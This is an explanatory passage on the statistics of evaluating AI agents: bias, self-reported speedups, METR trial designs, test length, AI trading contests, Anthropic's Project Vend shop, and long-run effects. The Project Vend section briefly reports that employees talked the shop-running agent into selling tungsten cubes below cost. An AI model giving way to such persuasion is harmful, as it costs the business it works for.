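Lewis and Rao illustrate this with the ad that breaks even by persuading one viewer in 6,000 to buy. Advertisers aim ads at likely buyers. Lewis and Rao calculate that if viewers were already 10% likelier to buy than other people, the bias would be 600 times the ad's effect. That figure treats the 10% as 10 percentage points (0.10 × 6,000 = 600), which is a large gap for a product that few people buy. If the 10% is instead a relative difference, so that 5% of other people buy and 5.5% of viewers would have bought without the ad, the half-point gap is still 30 times the ad's effect.

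Analysts usually adjust such comparisons for past purchases, age and anything else they know. For a small effect, the adjustment has to be nearly perfect. In Lewis and Rao's median campaign, the effect needed for a good return is 35 cents per person against a standard deviation of $75, which explains

¼ × (0.35/75)² = 0.0000054

of the variation in sales. Suppose the analyst overlooks something that differs between viewers and non-viewers and explains 0.0001 of the variation. By the same formula, it creates a gap of $1.50 per person, more than four times the effect. In studies of how schooling affects wages, by contrast, the bias is typically about an eighth of the effect.

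This kind of comparison can therefore be more reliable for large effects of AI than for small ones. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million records of work to compare 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times or not at all. They measured the change in firms' output after adoption and subtracted the change over the same period at firms that had not adopted the tools. This removes the effect of permanent differences between firms, but it assumes that output at all the firms would have followed similar trends without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the time firms spend on security reviews, legal approval and pilots varies for reasons unrelated to their growth.

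Chen and Stratton estimate that coding agents increased the lines of code added by 30%. If adopters would have grown 5 points faster even without the agents, the true increase would still be about 25%. But they found no significant increase in the number of tasks that firms completed, and they rule out an increase above 12%. A bias of 5 points would matter a great deal for that result, and another 300 million records from the same firms would not reveal it.

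### Self-reported speedups

Companies can ask thousands of users how much time AI saves them, which makes chance error small, but the answers are often far from measured times. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews comparisons of the two in software and medicine, and *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) tested people on simple tasks.

| Who | What they believed or expected | What researchers measured |
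|---|---|---|
| People doing simple tasks (*The efficiency-gain illusion*) | 56 seconds saved | 7.5 seconds saved |
| Developers building a small web server with Copilot (Lobentanzer) | about 35% more productive | 56% faster |
| 252 physicians using AI to write notes (Lobentanzer) | 86.5% thought they spent less time on notes | no link between perceived and measured savings |

A company cannot correct its staff's reported gains by subtracting the 40 points by which METR's early-2025 developers overestimated theirs, because the Copilot users underestimated their gain. The physicians' answers are even less useful, since those who reported a saving were no more likely to have had one than those who did not.

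Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group.

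Even an accurate answer about speed can overstate value, because AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an 8-hour day, at an hour each. AI doubles the speed of coding, and the engineer now writes eight pieces of code in the same four hours. With AI, the old day's work would take 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours, a gain of 50%. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pieces of code, it rises by 41%. Surveying people about the tasks they do now gives the highest of these figures, and the gap widens as AI gets better at some tasks than at others. If AI makes coding five times as fast and each piece used to take 5 hours, the three gains are 67%, 200% and 124%.

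### METR's alternatives and what they cost

METR proposes six ways to replace or supplement its design. Three are experiments, and each gives up some statistical power or answers a narrower question.

Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay would make it easier to get people to do every task as assigned. But at $150 an hour instead of $50, the same budget buys a third of the hours, so the minimum detectable effect grows by a factor of √3. For the new developers, it would rise from a 16% cut in time to about 26%.

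AI could instead be assigned by developer, so that each person uses it for everything or for nothing. Nobody could then hold back tasks for fear of having to do them by hand. But METR expects that more people would refuse to take part and that power would be lower. If lasting differences between developers account for a tenth of the variation in task time that forecasts don't explain, and each developer does 14 tasks, the variance of the estimate is (1 + 13 × 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 2.6 times what it is with assignment by task. METR would need nearly 150 developers to match the precision it gets from 57 with assignment by task.

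The third design gives everyone the same task, with or without AI, so developers cannot choose what to submit. Each person contributes one observation instead of fifteen or so, and differences in skill no longer cancel out. If times on a task have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, detecting a 20% cut in time requires about 114 people per group.

METR has since piloted a version of this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. They were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody has to work without AI in this design, which removes the main reason for refusing. But the result measures only the gain from one model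 over another on one task, not what either model adds compared with no AI.

Ordinary work produces plenty of data, so the main problem with using it to measure the value agents add is bias. METR had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of its staff's Claude Code sessions and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings factor ranged from 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a loose upper limit. Staff used the agent where they expected it to help, and one person would not have done 47% of their sampled work, by estimated time, without AI.

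Converting a speedup in coding into a gain for the whole job requires further assumptions. METR (2026) uses the formula

*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1)),

where *U* is the overall gain, *β* is the share of time that went to coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster coding has become, and *σ* measures how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else. If half the time went to coding and coding is now 8 times faster, the overall gain is 2.2 times with *σ* = 0.5 and 4.5 times with *σ* = 2. METR does not know which value is right for AI research, and more data on coding speed would not settle it.

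The choice of method mattered as much in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent 11 weeks on staff surveys, interviews and internal records, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot easily judge which analysis is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

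## How precision changes as a test runs longer

A company that has no more customers or workers to add to a test can usually still run it for longer. Extra weeks may bring in new customers, who narrow the confidence interval by enlarging the sample. If the extra weeks only add measurements of customers already in the test, each one narrows the interval by less than the last. Continuing the test after the agent's effect has ended makes the effect harder to detect, because the extra weeks add only ordinary variation in sales. These patterns apply to effects that are constant or brief, not ones that grow or fade over months.

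### New customers

Suppose the bicycle retailer receives 100 warranty claims a week. Its test of 400 claims then takes 4 weeks. To have a good chance of detecting the extra errors, it needs 2,120 claims, which take about 21 weeks to arrive. Each claim is a new observation, so halving the standard error means running the test four times as long.

Early results vary widely. In a paper on experiments at Microsoft, Kohavi et al. (2012) consider a 21-day test of a change that has no effect. They calculate that the estimate after one day has a 67% chance of falling outside the test's final 95% bounds, and the estimate after two days has a 55% chance.

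As more data come in, the running estimate drifts toward the true value, and this drift is easy to mistake for a trend. In one experiment comparing two identical versions, the estimate started out negative, climbed for four days and eventually settled at zero. Anyone who extended the line from those four days would have expected a gain by the sixth day.

### Measuring the same customers again

Often the same people stay in a test from start to finish. Suppose a company measures each of them in *T* periods, and the correlation between one person's results in any two periods is ρ. The variance of a person's average, compared with the variance of a single period, is

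(1 + (*T* − 1)ρ) / *T*.

This is the design effect for claims from the same worker, divided by the number of claims, with periods in place of claims.

| Correlation between periods | 1 period | 4 periods | 12 periods | No limit on periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

The minimum detectable effect shrinks with the square root of these factors. Twelve periods reduce it by 58% at a correlation of 0.1 but by only 5% at a correlation of 0.9, where a person's first result closely predicts the other eleven.

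In *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, Li and Yu (2024) of Google checked this formula on 500 YouTube experiments that kept each user in the same group throughout. If every day brought new users, using fourteen days of data instead of one would narrow a confidence interval by 73%. In these experiments, the interval narrowed by 58% for crashes and by only 24% for the number of people active each day.

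By the formula, those figures imply a correlation between days of about 0.11 for crashes and 0.55 for daily activity. Someone who opened YouTube every day last week will probably open it tomorrow, while a crash one day is a weak predictor of a crash the next. At a correlation of 0.55, even a test of unlimited length would narrow the interval by only 26% compared with a one-day test, and two weeks had already achieved almost all of that.

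A company can estimate the correlation from its own past tests without any data on individual customers. If *r* is the width of the interval after *T* days divided by its width after one day, then

ρ = (*r*² − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*).

Li and Yu used roughly this method to estimate the correlation for each outcome from 100 experiments. The formula then closely predicted how the intervals narrowed in 400 others.

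Adding customers always improves precision at least as much as adding days by the same factor. Quadrupling the number of customers cuts the variance to a quarter, but quadrupling the number of days does so only if the correlation is zero. YouTube can get the full reduction from extra days by drawing a new set of users each day, but then a user may have the new feature on Monday and lose it on Tuesday. This switching would be confusing with an AI agent that remembers earlier conversations, and the test could not measure what happens when customers use the agent for weeks.

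### Monthly profits

Profit is one of the outcomes worth measuring repeatedly. *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (McKenzie, 2012) notes that most randomized experiments in economics measure people once before the treatment and once after it. That works well for test scores, which are stable, but not for the profits of small businesses, which vary a lot from month to month. According to *Your RCT Has a Power Problem* (Lewis, 2026), McKenzie's data show a correlation of 0.16 to 0.39 between one month's profit and another's, compared with 0.60 to 0.80 for test scores.

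If a firm's profits in different months have a correlation of 0.25, four months of data give the same precision as one month from 2.3 times as many firms. Twelve months are equivalent to 3.2 times as many firms, and adding more months can't raise this above 4 times. The trial of an AI mentor with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs had a minimum detectable effect of about 22% of profit, assuming profit has a coefficient of variation of 1. If that figure is for a single month, averaging four months would lower it to 15%, and averaging a year would lower it to 12%.

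A longer test gains precision by covering more time. In the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, McKenzie explains that three monthly profit figures are no better than one accurate figure for the whole quarter. Researchers survey small businesses repeatedly because owners can't remember a whole quarter's profit. A company with its own accounts gains no precision by switching from monthly to daily figures for the same quarter.

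McKenzie also finds that taking two measurements after the treatment can be better than taking one before and one after. Adjusting for one earlier measurement multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², while averaging two later ones multiplies it by (1 + ρ)/2. The second factor is smaller when the correlation ρ is below 0.5. At 0.25, the factors are 0.94 and 0.63.

These calculations assume that every pair of months is equally correlated, but neighboring months are usually more correlated than distant ones. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighboring months and halves with each further month. The average correlation over all pairs of months in a year is then 0.15, and a twelve-month test cuts the variance to 22% of its one-month value. A constant correlation of 0.5 would cut it to 54%. For a simple average over the test, McKenzie's remedy is to use the average correlation in the formula.

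That remedy is not enough for a test that compares each firm's change from before the treatment to after it. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2020), in *Panel data and experimental design*, simulated such tests and found that McKenzie's formula made short tests much larger than necessary and long tests much too small. In a short test, the months before and after the start resemble each other closely, so the subtraction removes more noise than the formula assumes. In a long test, the added months partly repeat each other, so they add less information than the formula assumes. Burlig and colleagues derived a formula that uses the average correlation between months before the treatment, between months after it, and between the two periods. A company can estimate all three from past accounts.

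An extra month of testing may make a company's estimates more precise for some outcomes and not others. For this reason, McKenzie argues in the World Bank's *My practical tips for designing and analyzing powerful experiments* that it makes no sense to speak of "the" power of an experiment, but he still recommends measuring outcomes several times after the treatment.

### Intervals that hardly narrow

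Most online tests keep admitting new users while they run, so a longer test should have more people and more data on each. Kohavi et al. found that this made almost no difference to precision for some of Microsoft's main outcomes. For sessions per user, which measures how often each person comes back, the confidence interval for the percentage effect stayed about the same width over 31 days.

The width of that interval is proportional to the coefficient of variation divided by the square root of the number of users. The number of users grew over the month, but so did the coefficient of variation, because the standard deviation of sessions per user grew faster than the mean. As a result, the interval's width changed by less than 10%.

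Suppose a shop's website has 1,000 regulars who visit every day, plus 1,000 new visitors each day who never return.

| | After 7 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the group | 8,000 | 29,000 |
| Average sessions per user | 1.75 | 1.93 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.13 | 2.55 |
| Standard error of the average | 1.3% | 1.5% |

The number of users more than triples, but the estimate gets slightly less precise. Most of the variation comes from the regulars, and there are still 1,000 of them after four weeks. The other 28,000 users mainly widen the gap between the regulars and the average user.

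Kohavi et al. conclude that outcomes such as sessions per user need more users per day rather than more days. Estimates of click rates and many other outcomes become more precise as a test runs longer. A company testing whether an AI agent brings customers back more often should expect its outcome to behave like sessions per user, so it would do better to give the agent to half of its customers for one month than to a twentieth of them for ten months.

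### Weeks after the effect has ended

Suppose the retailer's accessories agent talks to each visitor once and adds 12 cents of sales per visitor that week, and nothing afterward. Visitors spend $4 a week on average, with a standard deviation of $40, and one week's spending is unrelated to the next week's. The total effect stays at 12 cents per visitor however long the retailer counts sales, but the standard deviation of total spending per visitor grows with the square root of the number of weeks.

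| Weeks of sales counted | Standard deviation per visitor | Effect as a share of sales | Power with 1.7 million visitors per group | Visitors per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 3% | 80% | 1.7 million |
| 4 | $80 | 0.75% | 29% | 7 million |
| 12 | $139 | 0.25% | 13% | 21 million |

If spending in any two weeks has a correlation of 0.1, the noise grows even faster, and the 12-week window needs 44 million visitors per group.

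A company can use the same arithmetic to decide whether another week is worth counting. If the noise is independent from week to week, an extra week raises power only if its effect is more than about half the average weekly effect so far. For the second week to raise power, its effect must be at least 41% of the first week's.

Johnson, Lewis and Reiley applied this reasoning at Yahoo! in *When Less Is More*, an experiment with 3 million users who had bought from a clothing retailer before. For two weeks, the treatment group saw the retailer's ads and the control group saw ads for Yahoo! Search. The campaign raised sales by 3.6%, and the added sales were worth roughly three times what the retailer spent on it, according to INFORMS's *Over 80% of online ad effect is on offline sales* (2017).

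The control ads showed which people in the control group would have seen the retailer's ads, and when. The team could then drop everyone in either group who saw no ad, and count the others' purchases only from their first ad onward. An ad cannot affect what someone bought before seeing it, so those earlier sales added only noise to the estimate. Discarding the unaffected half of the sales data made the estimate 31% more precise, the same gain as enlarging the sample to 5.3 million people. Adjusting for demographics and two years of past purchases added only 5%.

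A company can do the same with an agent if its software records when the agent would have opened a conversation with a customer in the control group. The company then counts sales from that moment in both groups.

Choosing when to stop measuring is harder than choosing when to start. In the 432 display ad experiments that Johnson and colleagues studied, the four weeks after a campaign added on average 6% to the gain in visitors and 16% to the gain in visits. The campaigns averaged 20 days, so including those four weeks raises the noise by about 55% but the measured effect on visits by only 16%. The test would then need about 1.8 times as many users for the same power.

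But in an earlier Yahoo! experiment, the effect of ads on sales lasted for weeks after the campaign. Lewis and Reiley, in *Does Retail Advertising Work?*, matched over a million customers of a major retailer and put the total effect on revenue at more than seven times the cost of the ads. Measuring sales only during the campaign would have missed part of that effect. A company can use a short window to find out whether its agent has any effect and a longer one to estimate how much it is worth, as long as it fixes both before the test.

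### One agent and no control group

Precision is hardest to improve when a single agent runs a whole business, such as a trading account or a shop. There are no other customers or workers to add to the test, so the only way to get more evidence is to run it longer.

Investors judge a trading account by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average annual return above a riskless investment, divided by the standard deviation of its annual returns. If a trading account beats a savings account by an average of 10 percentage points a year, and its annual returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, its Sharpe ratio is 1.

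After *Y* years, the standard error of the average annual return is the standard deviation divided by √*Y*. The average return is therefore *S*√*Y* standard errors above zero, where *S* is the Sharpe ratio. Detecting it with 80% power requires 2.8 standard errors, so

*Y* = (2.8 / *S*)².

| True Sharpe ratio | Time needed to show that the account beats a riskless investment |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 years |
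| 1 | 8 years |
| 2 | 2 years |
| 3 | 10 months |

Using daily prices does not shorten the test needed. With 252 trading days a year, the average daily return is 252 times smaller than the annual one and its standard deviation is √252 times smaller. There are 252 times as many observations, so the three factors cancel in the t-statistic. McKenzie's point about monthly and quarterly profits also applies here.

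Beating a riskless investment is also a low standard. Suppose an agent truly earns 5 points a year more than a stock index, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 10 points a year. The ratio for the gap is 0.5, so the gap would take 31 years to detect. Few companies would keep the same model, prompts and tools for even one year, so the original agent would be replaced long before the test ended.

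An account with many unrelated positions needs a shorter test, because each position adds independent data, as an additional customer would. If each of 100 independent positions has a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, the whole account has a ratio of 2. Positions that all rise and fall with the same market add much less information than the same number of independent ones.

### Contests between AI traders

Public contests between AI traders run for weeks. The best known is Alpha Arena, in which the research lab Nof1 gave six language models the same prompts and $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency. The aim, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, was to find out whether a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance.

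Season 1 ended on November 3, 2025, after just over two weeks. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* lists the results.

| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet | −$3,081 |
| Grok | −$4,531 |
| Gemini | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −$6,267 |

A two-week test can reliably detect only a Sharpe ratio of at least 2.8 × √26, or about 14. If luck alone typically moves a $10,000 account by $2,000 in two weeks, the model would have to make $5,600 on average for the test to reliably detect any skill.

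The results only partly support the title of Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The six models lost 28% on average. If their results are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 64% to a gain of 8%. The true uncertainty is larger because all six traded cryptocurrency during the same two weeks.

The standings also changed a lot. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, written before the season ended, showed DeepSeek in the lead with a 46% gain, but DeepSeek finished with a 5% gain.

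Season 1.5 began later that month. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reported that $320,000 was at stake and that Gemini 3 Pro led on the first day. Aigazine reported that a new version of Grok won with a 12% gain over two weeks. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the only two models to make money in season 1, were down about 40% from their starting balances shortly after season 1.5 closed. We would expect this reversal if luck had decided most of the ranking, but the market had also changed, and a model might do well in one market and not another.

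Trading fees are an exception, because they involve almost no chance and can be added up from an account statement after two weeks. According to Benzinga, Nof1 said that in early runs the agents traded too often and fees erased their small gains. In season 1, Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38.

*When Agents Trade* (2025) tested several designs of trading agent live for two months on stocks and other assets. The best result it highlights is a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla stock, which beat holding the shares. Over two months, an estimated Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about √6, or 2.4, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 11.3.

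That interval would suggest real skill if 6.47 were the only result, but it was picked from many combinations of agents and assets. If 50 agents with no skill traded independently for two months, the best would show a Sharpe ratio of about 5.5 on average. Two months of returns therefore cannot establish the study's conclusion that its agents show "genuine reasoning ability" in financial markets. A more convincing test would be to name the winning agent now and trade it for another year.

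*LiveTradeBench* (2025), another live test of models that manage portfolios, reports a disconnect between models' scores on conventional benchmarks and their results in markets, and attributes it to the benchmarks' failure to measure financial competence. That may be right, but even if benchmark scores predicted trading skill perfectly, they would show little connection with short-run returns, because luck would hide most of the differences in skill.

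### An AI-run shop

A shop's profit is much steadier than a trader's. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. After the first phase, Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius." The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value and that the shop lost money.

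In the second phase the shop became profitable, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The formula for trading accounts also works here, with weeks in place of years. If a shop makes $100 a week on average with a standard deviation of $100, it takes about 8 weeks to show that it makes a profit. A shop that seldom has a losing week needs less time. Anthropic can therefore be fairly confident that the later version of the shop made money.

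The cause of the improvement is much less certain. Between the phases, Claudius got newer models and software to track customers, and the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic says it kept changing the setup, with no clear boundary between phases. Because the changes overlapped with each other and with other events in the offices, more weeks of data would make the total improvement more certain but wouldn't show which change caused it.

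Anthropic could have created a control group by switching one tool on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Suppose one shop's weekly profit has a standard deviation of $100 and the tool truly adds $30 a week. If weeks are independent, the test needs about 174 weeks with the tool and 174 without it, which is nearly seven years. Running the test at four shops would shorten it to about 44 weeks with the tool and 44 without it at each shop, but it would still measure only that one tool.

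Some problems in the first phase could be found without such a test. When an agent sells a metal cube for less than the shop paid for it, the loss is the difference between two known prices, and Anthropic could see it the same day.

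## Effects that fade, grow or arrive late

The calculations for longer tests assumed that an agent's effect either stays constant or stops. If the effect changes gradually, even a very precise two-week test can misestimate the effect over a year.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. It defines the short-run effect as the effect on the people in the test after 7 days, or after the platform's usual test length. It defines the long-run effect as the effect on all users after a longer time that suits the business. A company that pays for an agent all year cares about the long-run effect, but most online experiments last two weeks or less.

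The two effects can differ for four reasons, shown here with the bicycle retailer's agents.

| What happens after the test | Example at the retailer | A two-week test |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty wears off | Customers chat with the accessories agent out of curiosity, then stop | Overstates the value |
| Users learn | Workers find out which drafts they can trust | Understates the value, or overstates it if users learn to ignore the agent |
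| Costs accumulate | Workers forget warranty rules because the agent applies them | Overstates the value |
| Outcomes arrive late | A customer with a wrongly refused claim buys the next bicycle elsewhere | Overstates the value, unless it is the benefit that comes late |

### Novelty

When Pinterest added a notification badge, the number of people using the service each day rose by 7%. The gain later shrank to 2.5%. The badge was still worth having, but an agent whose benefit shrank in the same way might not be. If a company needed a 4% gain in sales to cover the agent's fees, a short test would favor an agent that loses money, even though it still increases sales.

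The workshop participants disagreed about how often novelty changes a decision. One platform discards the first few days of every test, while others thought the problem rarely matters. Discarding a few days helps only if the novelty is gone by then. A falling estimate in the first week may be chance drift rather than novelty wearing off.

### Learning

Learning can hide most of an effect from a short test. According to the workshop participants, changes to how social media platforms rank content affect daily use with a half-life of about a month, meaning that the effect takes a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect approaches its long-run size *L* along an exponential curve, then after *t* days it is

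*L* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/30)).

On day 14 the effect is 28% of its final size, and its average over the first two weeks is only 15%. A two-week test therefore needs about 47 times as many users as it would if the whole effect appeared on the first day. Over 90 days the average is 58% of the final size, so a 90-day test needs 3 times as many.

A change over time in the gap between two groups is a poor measure of learning, because the agent's immediate effect also changes with the season and with other updates to the website. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google avoided this problem when it studied whether people learn to ignore search ads. Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser, and used two designs.

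In a post-period, Google ends the treatment and shows both groups the same thing. Any remaining difference in behavior must come from what the groups experienced before. But Google can measure that difference only after the treatment ends, which can take months.

The other design produces results while the treatment is still running. One group has the new version throughout. Each day, Google also draws a fresh random group from a large pool of people who normally see the old version, and shows them the new one for that day. Both groups see the same version on any given day, so differences between them come from what they saw on earlier days.

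Suppose the retailer does this with its accessories agent, and after three months sales per visitor are $4.00 in the control group, $4.12 among visitors who have the agent for the first time, and $4.05 among those who have had it all along. The agent's immediate effect is a gain of 12 cents, but visitors' experience with it reduces the gain by 7 cents, to 5 cents in the long run. With a standard deviation of $40 per visitor, detecting the 7-cent difference takes about 5 million visitors per group. A group new to the agent is also unsuitable for testing an agent that needs several conversations to become useful.

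In ten Google experiments with different ad settings, users' willingness to click moved roughly exponentially toward a new stable level. People who saw too many poor ads clicked less on later ones, so a short test might have favored showing more ads. In response, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. Such changes in behavior can take far longer than a typical test. In an experiment with audio ads at the music service Pandora, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months.

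### Accumulating costs

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied Cursor, the AI code editor used in METR's early-2025 trial. They found 806 open-source projects whose files showed that someone had set up Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared monthly changes in these projects with those in 1,380 matched projects that never adopted it.

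| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6%, not significant | +55% in the first month, +14.5% in the second, no significant gain later |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | Significant gains only in the first two months |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30.3% | Lasting |
| Code complexity, a score for how hard code is to understand | +41.6% | Lasting |

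A two-week trial would have fallen inside the best month and ended before most of the extra complexity could slow anyone down.

By He et al.'s coefficients, a 41.6% rise in complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by about 22%. This slows later work, but complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the whole gain from Cursor. They therefore suspect that many developers tried Cursor eagerly, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects still produced more in months when developers were changing their Cursor settings. This supports their explanation only weakly, because those are also months in which somebody was working on the project.

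The complexity figure also needs careful interpretation, because larger programs are more complex and Cursor projects grew faster. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues find that Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no clear effect on warnings. Most of the added complexity therefore came from writing more code, which a company may want. The projects also chose to adopt Cursor, half of them had three contributors or fewer, and some projects in both groups probably used other AI tools. A company with mandatory code review might see less complexity and less abandonment.

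Workers can also lose skill gradually as they use an agent, and the loss stays hidden while the agent is available. A post-period like Google's can measure it. The retailer could give the support agent to a random half of its workers for three months, then have everyone handle claims by hand for a few weeks. If the workers who had the agent now take 44 minutes per claim and the others take 40, three months with the agent have made them 4 minutes slower per claim. Detecting that difference takes about 880 claims per group if the claims are independent, and more after accounting for the design effect. A test that switches the agent on and off claim by claim would miss the loss, because the same workers handle claims with and without the agent. Their slower manual work would lengthen the control times and make the agent look better.

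### Late outcomes

Refunds, repeat calls and lost customers take time to appear. The retailer finds two-thirds of its extra errors more than 30 days after the claim, so a 30-day follow-up would miss most of them. A test that enrolls claims for 4 weeks and follows each for 90 days takes about 17 weeks.

Lost customers can take longer still, and their early behavior sometimes points the wrong way. Sigerson and colleagues collect several cases:

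- Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately gave some users less relevant results. They put more effort into refining their searches, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.
- Facebook removed some of the quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month they saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users.
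- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the group without the change.

In Facebook's case a short test overstates the value of the change, and in YouTube's it understates it.

Such reversals appear to be rare. Researchers at Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a significant result in one direction became significant in the other. Most workshop participants also thought published work exaggerates the problem, since a reversal makes a better story. But companies run few long experiments and tend to stop those with very bad early results, so nobody has a representative count. Reversals are most common in changes to content quality, in games that push players hard to spend money, and in some price tests. A sales agent that pressures customers to buy somewhat resembles those games, so a reversal is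 a greater concern there than with an agent that drafts warranty replies.

### Long-term holdout groups

The most direct way to measure a long-run effect is to keep a control group after launch. In a long-term holdout, the company gives the agent to nearly everyone but withholds it from a small random group for months or years, then compares the two groups.

A holdout costs money in two ways. The company gives up whatever the agent would have added for the people without it, and it has to maintain the old way of working. Suppose the retailer has its workers handle a random tenth of its claims by hand for a year, or 520 claims, and the other 4,680 with the agent. The retailer would then have about an 83% chance of detecting the 3 extra errors per 100 claims. If the agent adds $1.50 per claim, the holdout costs $780, plus the cost of keeping workers practiced at handling claims by hand.

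A holdout with 5% of customers needs about 5.3 times as many customers in total as an even split for the same power. Even a very long test can be imprecise. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* reports a nine-year experiment that compared people who saw ads with people who did not. Among American users, the estimated effect of ads on the value they got from the service runs from a fall of 24% to a rise of 8%.

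Holdouts also lose members when cookies disappear. Miller and Skiera (2023), in *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions*, followed the cookies of 54,127 users for two and a half years and found that a cookie lasted 279 days on average. If cookies disappear at a constant rate, 72% remain after three months, about half after six months and 27% after a year. A person who deletes a cookie and returns looks like a new visitor, and Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* explains that the website may then assign them to a different group.

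People who lose their cookie and return are assigned again, so with a 5% holdout, 95% of those who land in it have already had the agent. If everyone who loses a cookie returns and no new customers arrive, roughly 70% of the holdout will have had the agent after a year, and most of any effect that depends on long use will have disappeared from the comparison. Assigning people by customer account instead of by cookie avoids this, but only for customers who log in.

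Some customers also leave because of the agent, which biases averages that count only active customers. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 customers who spend an average of $10 a month, and the agent drives away 100 customers who spend $2 each. Sales fall 2%, but spending per remaining customer rises from $10 to $10.89. The company should divide total sales by everyone it originally assigned, including those who left.

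Employees may not accept a holdout at all, as Microsoft's Copilot experiment showed.

### The surrogate index

A company that cannot wait to measure a long-run effect may be able to predict it from short-run results. The best-known method is the surrogate index, which combines several short-run outcomes into one prediction (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, *The Surrogate Index*, 2025). Each outcome is called a surrogate because it stands in for the later one, as tumor size may stand in for survival in a cancer trial.

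Suppose the retailer wants to know how its accessories agent affects sales per customer over a year, but can only test it for a month. It begins with records of past customers, whom it has followed for a year, and fits a regression that predicts a customer's yearly sales from the first month:

predicted yearly sales = $150 + $50 × orders − $40 × complaints.

It then runs the test for a month, applies the formula to every customer in it, and compares the average predictions.

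| Per customer | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in the first month | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.03 |
| Complaints in the first month | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.03 |
| Predicted sales over a year | $158.00 | $158.30 | +$0.30 |

With a linear formula, the predicted effect is the sum of the effect on each surrogate times its coefficient: $50 × 0.03 − $40 × 0.03 = $0.30. Counting only the orders would have given $1.50.

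The prediction is correct on average if three assumptions hold:

- Unconfoundedness means that the groups in the test do not differ in other ways that affect the results. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy means that once the company knows a customer's short-run outcomes and background, knowing whether the customer had the agent would not improve the prediction of yearly sales. The agent must therefore affect yearly sales only through first-month orders and complaints.
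- Comparability means that customers with the same first month and background have the same prospects in the old records as in the test.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training program in Riverside, California, where a randomized trial had followed people for nine years. The program raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The effect was larger at first, averaging 11.7 points over the first six quarters, so using that average as the long-run estimate would have overstated the effect. Athey and colleagues fitted their index on data from three other places in California and applied it to Riverside's first six quarters, which gave an estimate of 6.1 points. With only Riverside's first quarter, the method gave 1.1 points, which was much too low.

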